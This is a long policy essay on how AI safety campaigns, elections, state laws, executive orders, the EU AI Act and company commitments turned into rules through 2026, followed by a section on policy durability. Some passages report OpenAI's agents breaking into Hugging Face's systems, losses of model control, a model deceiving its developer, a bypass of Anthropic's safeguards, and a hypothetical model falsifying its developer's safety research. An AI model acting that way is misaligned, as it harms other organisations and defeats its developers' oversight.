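Small groups can still get attention by breaking rules, for example by blocking a laboratory's doors. Moderate campaigners often fear that this will discredit them too. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, they described animal-rights or climate movements with a moderate group and a more radical one. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics,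 apparently because this made the moderates look more reasonable. Radical demands on their own didn't have this effect.

If that carries over to AI, Amodei's licensing plan might look moderate next to a group that chains itself to a data centre, but not next to one that only asks for a permanent ban. Such tactics seem to hurt the groups that use them, though. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that blocking traffic or damaging property reduced support for the movement behind it.

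Outside the laboratory, Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But Friends of the Earth was already well known, whereas most people couldn't name a moderate AI safety group, so a blockade over AI might leave them knowing the cause only through the blockaders. These studies also measured attitudes, usually soon after the event, and a small rise in support for Friends of the Earth may not change any votes in parliament.

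### Money and the midterms

Election spending is supposed to work by convincing politicians that they could lose their seats for supporting or opposing AI regulation, without having to persuade them that AI matters. In the 2026 American midterms, Leading the Future, which had $125 million, spent against regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The AI populists targeted ten candidates in the general election.

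Published totals for this money differ, though they may all be correct. The $125 million was raised but not necessarily all spent, so it can't be compared directly with a tally of advertisements. Transfers between groups can also be counted twice. If a super PAC gives $10 million to an affiliate and the affiliate spends it on television, a tracker that adds up both groups' outgoings will show $20 million. Non-profits that pay for advertising about issues don't have to disclose as much as super PACs do, so some money never appears in federal election records. The most useful figure for judging influence is spending for or against named candidates, counted only for the group that finally paid for it.

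Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The super PAC had enough money to aim at more than one seat, and attacking Bores warned legislators everywhere what might happen if they wrote a similar law. The result of his Manhattan primary is therefore a poor test of the strategy. Voters there had many other reasons to choose between the candidates, and legislators in other states who quietly drop a bill don't announce that a super PAC was the reason.

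All ten of the populists' targets lost, which looks like the best record of any group, but a group can choose targets who are already in trouble. If each of the ten had a 90 per cent chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 35 per cent of the time without the group's help. Races aren't independent in a year with a strong national swing, which makes ten losses by chance even more likely. The same caution applies to any super PAC that reports a high success rate after backing safe incumbents.

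The country swung toward the Democrats in 2026, and they won control of Congress. Suppose a Democrat who promised to regulate AI gained six points on the previous election while Democrats nationally gained five. The extra point could reflect the candidate's personality, the opponent's mistakes, local issues and all the advertising, as well as AI. Comparing districts where the AI groups spent money with districts where they didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because the groups had reasons for choosing those districts. They could learn more by randomly choosing which of several similar areas see an advertisement, though few campaigns would willingly stop advertising to some voters in a close race.

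Anger about data centres makes the results even harder to interpret. By spring 2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were organising against them, and Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby. Many of these people object to electricity bills, noise and water use. They might vote against the same candidates as someone who fears superintelligence, but cheaper electricity or moving the site to the next county would satisfy them. A new member of Congress who won because of these voters has good reason to regulate power prices but little reason to address recursive self-improvement.

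Local opponents of data centres may be slowing AI more than anyone else, although those who signed petitions about noise weren't asking for that. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centre construction in 2025. If companies couldn't build elsewhere, this would reduce the computing power available for training.

### From support to votes

The votes in the June debate show roughly how far ControlAI's signatures are from a majority. The government defeated the three amendments that went to a vote with between 246 and 258 votes. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, so even if all of them had voted for NC12 against their party's wishes, it would have needed some 200 more votes. A campaign can win without those numbers if ministers adopt its idea, which is roughly how most amendments succeed, but then the minister's opinion matters more than the number of signatures.

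Unlike polls, signatures identify particular people who have taken a public position and would find it awkward to reverse it. That makes them a better guide to who will propose the next amendment than to whether it will pass. From a poll showing that 69 per cent of people are concerned, a minister can infer that a law probably wouldn't be unpopular, but not whether people would still want it if it delayed a medicine or raised the price of a service they use. Election victories put sympathetic people in office, but they then have to divide their time among hundreds of other issues.

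A recorded vote on a specific bill would be much better evidence than any of these, especially if some members defied their leaders or powerful donors to support it. Casar's narrower bill on recursive self-improvement could get such a vote in 2027. Until then, nobody knows how many of the politicians who say humans must stay in control of AI would vote for a law that hurts their own side.

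## What political pressure has turned into law since 2023

Some politicians have already voted on AI safety laws, mostly in American state legislatures. Several bills there originally required companies to prevent catastrophes, but the resulting laws mostly require companies to publish their plans for doing so. Presidents and governors have moved faster than legislators by issuing executive orders, but their successors can cancel them.

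### California's two attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

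Much of the industry fought SB 1047. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within 15 months OpenAI was lobbying against the bill, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, warning that the bill threatened California's innovation economy. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

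A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirement, according to a California State Assembly summary, is that large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework for their frontier models. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records law and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

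A serious argument for starting this way begins with a dilemma described in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Regulating early may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own precautions because they know most about the technology, and the state checks their claims.

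But each company largely writes the rule it has to follow. Suppose a laboratory's framework promises to test every model for hacking skills before its staff use it. If the laboratory skips the test, the attorney general can take it to court. But if the laboratory first publishes a new framework without that promise and explains the change, skipping the test probably breaks no law.

### The attack that nobody had to report

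SB 53 was about six months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Wiener said that settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

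On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no other major laboratory had yet asked for changes.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August without waiting for an amendment and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging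 Face contacted it days later. Its first page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

Opponents of AI-specific laws can fairly point out that older laws covered conduct that the new one missed. But a lawsuit is a slow way to control a laboratory, and Bonta could bring this one only because somebody had made the attack public.

### What Newsom's order did

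Newsom responded on 18 September with the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives as reasons the hacking incidents, apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and the calls from company leaders for stricter rules. It asked state agencies for advice, within two months, on four changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
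- having such verifiers check companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular tests of whether it works
- widening the list of reportable incidents to include losses of control like the recent ones

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that some of this had been in the bill Newsom vetoed. The order doesn't require AI companies to do anything, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

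Newsom's executive order sped up two statutes he had signed the week before. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The order requires the state to publish its criteria for the SB 813 organisations by May 2027 and prepare the register by December 2027. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could drop the deadlines by signing a new order, but would need the legislature to repeal the statutes.

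The agencies' advice appeared in November and went further than the order had asked. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it. The agencies recommended that the state set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and that independent testers test models during training, development and deployment. They also recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order a company to shut a model down.

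In December, legislators introduced bills that would enact some of these proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He considers SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, much more aggressive. It would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and set minimum spending on safety and security, and it could allow the government to limit how fast capabilities advance. He supports both bills, but writes that he wouldn't have supported one like SB 27 a year earlier.

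### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that this version covered models that cost more than $100 million or exceeded a certain amount of computation, and was meant to stop them from causing "critical harm". The June version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act drops this ban and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but it creates an office to oversee developers.

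Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company complies with its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with weak standards could pass.

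| Law | Duties to prevent harm | Duties to disclose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Be able to shut models down; hold back those with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan; undergo outside audits; report incidents | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Follow the company's own framework | Publish the framework; report critical incidents and internal risks to the state | In force |
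| RAISE Act as passed, New York (2025) | Don't deploy models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Replaced by the amended act |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York (2026) | Follow the company's own framework | Publish the framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Follow the company's own framework | Publish the framework; report incidents; undergo yearly audits | Starts January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

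California and New York both dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model but kept most of the duties to disclose. Disclosure rules are easier to pass because nobody has to decide in advance how much risk is unreasonable, and a company that says it is careful looks bad if it refuses to explain how. They may also be wiser, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

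*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because companies will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

The laws' own sponsors consider them insufficient. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from the three states, including Wiener and Alex Bores, called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They think coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. They don't want the framework to replace legislation, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

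Soon after writing the three laws, their sponsors turned to the companies for help, evidently knowing that none of the laws can slow a laboratory that follows its own framework. Their request also raises the antitrust problem that worries Amodei, because states can't exempt a deal between competitors from federal law simply by asking for the deal.

### Washington's orders

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, so federal policy has depended mainly on presidents. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government. He used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence. The requirement ended in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

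Trump then turned against state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The Governor of California warned in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order put California's rules on frontier models and child safety at risk. But a president can't override a state law by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A year later SB 53 was still in force and Illinois had passed a stricter law.

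Congress could still override state AI laws, which Trump's order couldn't do. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws specifically about developing AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If it passed as drafted, it could block parts of California's current proposals.

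An administration that had promised to deregulate AI imposed the toughest control so far on an American developer. Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after negotiations.

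An executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. Axios reports that the White House denied approving or disapproving OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6. In October the legal publication Lawfare nevertheless described the system as de facto licensing. That seems right, because a company that had just watched a rival lose its best products for almost three weeks wouldn't feel free to decline a voluntary test.

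### Fast, strong and easy to reverse

The Commerce Department could act quickly because Congress had already given it power over exports for reasons of national security. It didn't need a vote, a public consultation or a definition of superintelligence. It can stop a product altogether, whereas SB 53 mostly leads to fines. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual challenges in court, so a company whose model has been stopped has good reason to negotiate.

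The same features make this kind of control easy to reverse. Officials who can restrict a model by letter can lift the restriction the same way. No legislature has to explain the change, and no outside group has a right to object. When Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty, its supporters had nothing to defend in court.

Officials can also use discretion for purposes other than safety. A few months before the government restricted Anthropic's models over a safety flaw, it had tried to cut the company off from federal business for refusing a contract term. A published standard would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a punishment. Axios reports that the government and the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards must be to justify intervention, and quotes a source who thought such a measure might have made the export controls unnecessary. In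 early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework.

Officials also need expertise to use discretion well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan. Without the money to examine models properly, an agency with the power to block them is likely to rely on whoever complains first.

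Executive control could have lasted for years if the president had wanted it to, and it made companies more cautious. But a company planning a model for 2029 can't know whether the next president will require testing, forbid states from requiring it, or do neither.

### Europe's law and its later dates

The European Union's AI Act has lasted better than Biden's order, but politicians have weakened parts of the wider programme. Supporters of strict rules wanted the act to cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. France had proposed this in 2022, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for those models. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, links this change to the rise of the French company Mistral. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, had warned that the act could kill the company if complying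 cost too much.

The act's rules for general-purpose models survived and have applied since August 2025. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 53, the act requires developers to reduce risk regardless of what they have promised.

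A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The act still applies to companies that refuse. On the act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Because this power is so recent, there is little record of enforcement to judge.

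The rules that require human oversight of high-risk systems have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed. It also withdrew a separate directive that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the act.

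Missing standards are a real difficulty, since a hospital can't buy a compliant system until someone defines compliance. But every delay gives opponents time to ask for another delay. The AI Now Institute had warned in 2025 of growing pressure to soften Europe's digital laws by changing how officials apply them rather than the text.

The slowness of European lawmaking delays the AI Act but also makes it harder to undo. Postponing part of the act took a Commission proposal, months of negotiation and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers in one day.

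### Promises companies can rewrite

When the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the law's effect depends on how readily the company changes that framework. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

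Competition has since weakened some of these promises. OpenAI's safety framework from April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, arguing that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

The argument that stopping alone would do no good has some merit, and it is much the same as the case for binding every company by law. But a promise to stop was supposed to matter most when stopping would hurt the company, and a company facing strong competitors can nearly always make this argument.

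Some commitments have lapsed. In 2024, leading AI companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort at the 2025 conference to replace it.

Others have become stricter. Constantin reports that after the July attack OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules and Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait before new models help with AI research. Anthropic also kept its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare when the Pentagon threatened its business. Voluntary commitments can therefore survive pressure, but that depends on the people running the company. SB 53 improves on this a little by requiring a company that weakens its framework to do so publicly and give a reason.

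### Did safety advocates move too early?

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made politicians curious about AI and willing to take advice. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who takes the risks seriously, argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates wasted this first opportunity by seeking rules for dangers that hadn't yet appeared.

He thinks such rules are hard to sustain because people notice the paperwork and lost opportunities immediately, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Advocates also had to describe the dangers vividly to get attention. Some politicians came to believe that AI could already help terrorists make a pathogen, and when evidence in 2024 suggested that the current danger was limited, the advocates lost credibility.

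SB 1047 also united companies, investors and academics against it, and many stayed opposed after Wiener made concessions. Leicht expected this coalition to return better organised at the next attempt. He would have preferred to use the political opening to develop institutions such as the British and American AI safety institutes, which could build expertise and a reputation before being asked to enforce a controversial rule.

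In a later essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht explains why he thought the movement had so little leverage. Voters supported safety rules in polls but cared more about other issues. Democrats hadn't adopted the cause, but Republicans already associated it with them. And its demands were too expensive to pass Congress quietly with support from both parties. He warned against "poisoned wins", including another fight over a state bill like SB 1047, because advocates would be blamed for every unpopular effect of such laws.

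The revocation of Biden's order supports him, and so does the money behind Leading the Future, the organised opposition he predicted. His preference for institutions has a more mixed record, because opponents can weaken an institution without abolishing it. Britain's institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute and still tests the strongest models. The American one became CAISI. It is short of money, and its new mission includes guarding against foreign regulation of American technology.

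The best evidence against Leicht comes from Illinois, where the House of Representatives passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). The vote came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain it. SB 315 builds on a law that California passed a year after SB 1047 failed. If the fight over SB 1047 had turned politicians against such laws, at least a few Illinois Republicans would probably have voted no.

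Leicht could answer that the Illinois law places little burden on companies, since they already write safety frameworks and the audits don't start until 2028. Under his theory, such measures can pass with support from both parties. But he had also advised advocates to keep their distance from state bills, and in Illinois they got the country's first compulsory audits with little visible political damage.

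California's change of course also counts against Leicht's argument, though less clearly. Newsom rejected a kill switch in 2024 but later included one in his own order, and OpenAI asked for a stronger version of a law it had fought. The memory of SB 1047 doesn't seem to have hurt either proposal. However, Newsom and OpenAI both changed position after a frightening accident, and Leicht had said that advocates might do better to wait until the risks were more tangible. He also said that his argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous too suddenly for any warning, but in 2026 there was a warning, and people were still able to act on it.

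### What campaigns did and what the accident did

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois vote all came before July 2026, so legislators, researchers and campaigners had to argue for them mostly from what AI might do, and they won duties to disclose. After the attack, powerful people began to propose duties to prevent harm, including state shutdown orders, verifiers inside laboratories and limits on automated research. No American legislature had passed any of these by early December.

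The accident seems to have determined when politicians acted, and earlier campaigns seem to have shaped much of what they proposed. Newsom was responding to two months of alarming news in September 2026, but Wiener had already put the kill switch and the outside audit into SB 1047 two years before. Whittlestone had recommended this kind of preparation in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She expects political interest in AI safety to rise and fall, and wants advocates to have proposals ready for when an incident raises it. On this view SB 1047 was useful even though it failed, which is hard to reconcile with Leicht's account, in which advocates can use their political capital only once.

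Some of what followed had causes other than the campaigns. An administration that had dismissed the cause of AI safety imposed the export controls on Anthropic because of a security flaw. Bonta's lawsuit relies on laws much older than any AI campaign. An accident can also move people whom years of advocacy had not, as happened with OpenAI.

When an accident creates the pressure for a law, people tend to write the rules too narrowly, against the accident they have just seen. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would cover a model that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. Under that wording, a developer wouldn't have to report a model that quietly falsified the developer's own safety research, because the model wouldn't have broken into anyone else's system.

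## What earlier technology campaigns show about lasting rules

The attack on Hugging Face made politicians willing to act on AI, but any law that results will have to last after voters and ministers have lost interest. Political scientists have studied why some laws survive and others decay, and several earlier campaigns against dangerous technologies have run long enough to test their theories.

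### Why laws survive or decay

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem usually goes through five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who feel sure that somebody can fix the problem quickly. Next, people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. They get discouraged or bored, and their interest moves to a newer problem. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest. But the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually outlive it, so the problem still gets more attention than it did at the start.

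If Downs is right, campaigners have only a short time to set up an institution while the public is alarmed. He thought problems fade from public attention in this way when most people don't suffer from them directly, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from whatever causes them, and when they stop being exciting. Losing control of AI fits the first two conditions so far, but it fits the third badly because new models keep AI in the news.

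Downs's own example of a lasting institution did not last much longer. He pointed out that the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty, still existed after the public had lost interest in poverty. Three years after he wrote, a successor agency replaced it, and the Reagan administration closed that agency in 1981. But Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, outlived both agencies.

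Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after it than before. This partly supports Downs, but replacing a strong agency with a weak one also counts as activity, so the figures can't show whether governments were still doing anything useful.

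The political scientist Eric Patashnik has studied how reforms come undone after they pass. His book *Reforms at Risk* covers American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement, according to Brown University. Kelman (2008), who led the procurement reforms, notes in *How to sustain reforms* that most of the reforms in Patashnik's book were later weakened. They helped the public, but each person gained only a little, so few people organised to defend them. The groups that lost had much more at stake, and they could fight the reforms again in the courts, in the agencies or under the next Congress.

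The timing of costs and benefits also matters. The IBM Center for The Business of Government cites Patashnik's example of a 1988 reform of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The reform made them pay premiums immediately for benefits that would come later, and Congress repealed it after they protested. Airline deregulation proved much more durable because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and airlines rebuilt their routes around the new system, so the old one could soon no longer be restored.

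In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that laws are most vulnerable in their first decade. He cited research that gives a new federal programme a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of changing substantially or ending. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change substantially or end within ten years. Laws passed with votes from both parties survive better than laws passed with the same number of votes from one party, which is encouraging for the Illinois audit law, which passed unanimously. Patashnik puts little weight on opinion polls from the time a law passes, and he thinks organised groups with a stake in the law matter more.

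The general name for this process is policy feedback, in which a law creates supporters or opponents who later strengthen or weaken it. Béland, Campbell and Weaver, in *Policy Feedback*, trace the idea to a 1935 remark by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider that "new policies create a new politics". One of their examples is the pension system for Union veterans of the American Civil War. It required a large Bureau of Pensions, which then lobbied within the government to expand the pensions. But a law can also create feedback that weakens it, for example by imposing visible burdens on people who are able to oppose it. Béland and colleagues say researchers have mostly studied feedback that strengthens laws, so their work may make laws look more durable than they are.

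Under this theory, a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe starts with a serious disadvantage. Its benefit, as Leicht pointed out, is a disaster that doesn't happen, while the companies that pay for it are few, rich and well informed. The details of a law can partly offset this. Illinois's yearly audits, for example, will give auditing firms a reason to oppose repeal, whether or not the audits make anyone safer.

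### Measures that barely passed

It is hard to tell how much a political victory matters from laws that lasted. Popular laws are more likely both to pass and to last, so many of them would have passed eventually anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied close votes to address this problem and summarises the results in *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023).

He collected more than 800 state policies on which Americans had voted since 1900 in close referendums, those decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that wins 50.4 per cent of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49.6 per cent, but only the first becomes law, so any later difference between measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed is mostly due to passing. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

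After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the measures that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Most of the failed measures that eventually passed did so within a few decades, and after that the gap closed only slowly. Freitas-Groff thinks a narrow win probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time a policy is in force, whereas charities that fund political campaigns often assume about five. When a reader objected that the estimate overstated the benefits, he said he could accept a figure of 50 to 100 years.

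His explanation is that a referendum draws unusual attention to a policy, and once that attention fades, the voters' decision stays in place because few people try to reopen it. He found no evidence that voters change their minds after a measure passes, or that policies build their own support. This fits poorly with the theory of policy feedback, which holds that laws survive because they acquire defenders.

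The two accounts may describe different kinds of laws. Patashnik studied big federal reforms with powerful opponents, while many of the referendums in Freitas-Groff's sample probably had no powerful opponents who cared for long. Freitas-Groff's own results fit this explanation. Policies lasted about equally well regardless of their political topic or the size of their effects, but those that directly affected more people or had more news coverage beforehand were less persistent. He found similar persistence in smaller samples of laws from Congress and referendums abroad. However, bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so winning the first time made less difference there.

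AI laws would be near the less persistent end of this range. A rule can't survive through inattention while a group like Leading the Future is spending money on elections to get rid of it. Congress can also override a state law even if the state's own voters support it.

The study also measures only whether a policy, or some version of it, is still in force, not whether anyone enforces it or whether it works. Freitas-Groff recognises this and suggests that because policies last so long politically, changes in technology, such as transformative AI, may do more to limit their effects.

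Persistence would preserve mistakes too. If legislators set a reporting threshold too high and then lose interest, their inattention will make it hard for opponents to repeal the law, but also for supporters to lower the threshold. This is some reason to wait until a good rule is ready, though the study also suggests that a narrow defeat can last for decades.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

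The campaign for meaningful human control over weapons is the closest precedent for the campaign for human control over AI, since it concerns some of the same technology and uses much the same slogan. In April 2013, Article 36 published its proposal and joined Human Rights Watch and other groups in launching the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The groups wanted a treaty to ensure that a machine never chooses and attacks a human target by itself.

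They took the idea to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that governments extend by adding protocols on particular weapons. This was a reasonable choice, because in 1995 the convention's members had banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. The members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and formed a group of government experts, which began meeting in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 legally non-binding guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

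The phrase "meaningful human control" attracted support partly because it was vague. A government could endorse it without saying whether a commander must approve each target or may send a weapon to search an area for an hour. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive that doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Vague language helps a campaign gain support, but the disagreement returns when someone has to write a rule.

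Every member of the CCW can block a decision, so supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it passed another by 166 to 3. These resolutions called for reports and consultations but don't oblige anyone to restrict a weapon. The United States voted for both but opposed another resolution in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

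That deadline passed in Geneva in November 2026, at the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the planned protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. The draft still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions at about two on Saturday morning, but by half past three those words were gone. "Negotiate" had also become "elaborate", reportedly because the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

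The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war are enough. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". Løvold, who wants a treaty, thinks its supporters will have to seek one elsewhere. The ambassador has a point, since the experts will at last be working on a text, but Russia and the United States can each block that text in 2028 as easily as they blocked the mandate in 2026.

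Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives an idea of how far the campaign has come, though JURIST describes the same states more cautiously, as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument. The 98 don't include the countries whose agreement would matter most. A rule wouldn't yet benefit anyone much, and armies with advanced weapons gain from not having one. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't can be the same machine with different software.

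Supporters could copy the campaign against landmines, which left the same convention when the convention's members couldn't agree on a ban. Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and they finished a treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. A treaty among willing countries can be much stricter than one that needs every country's consent, but its members may reconsider when a rival outside the treaty frightens them. Supporters of a national ban on superintelligence face the same difficulty.

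### The UK Climate Change Act

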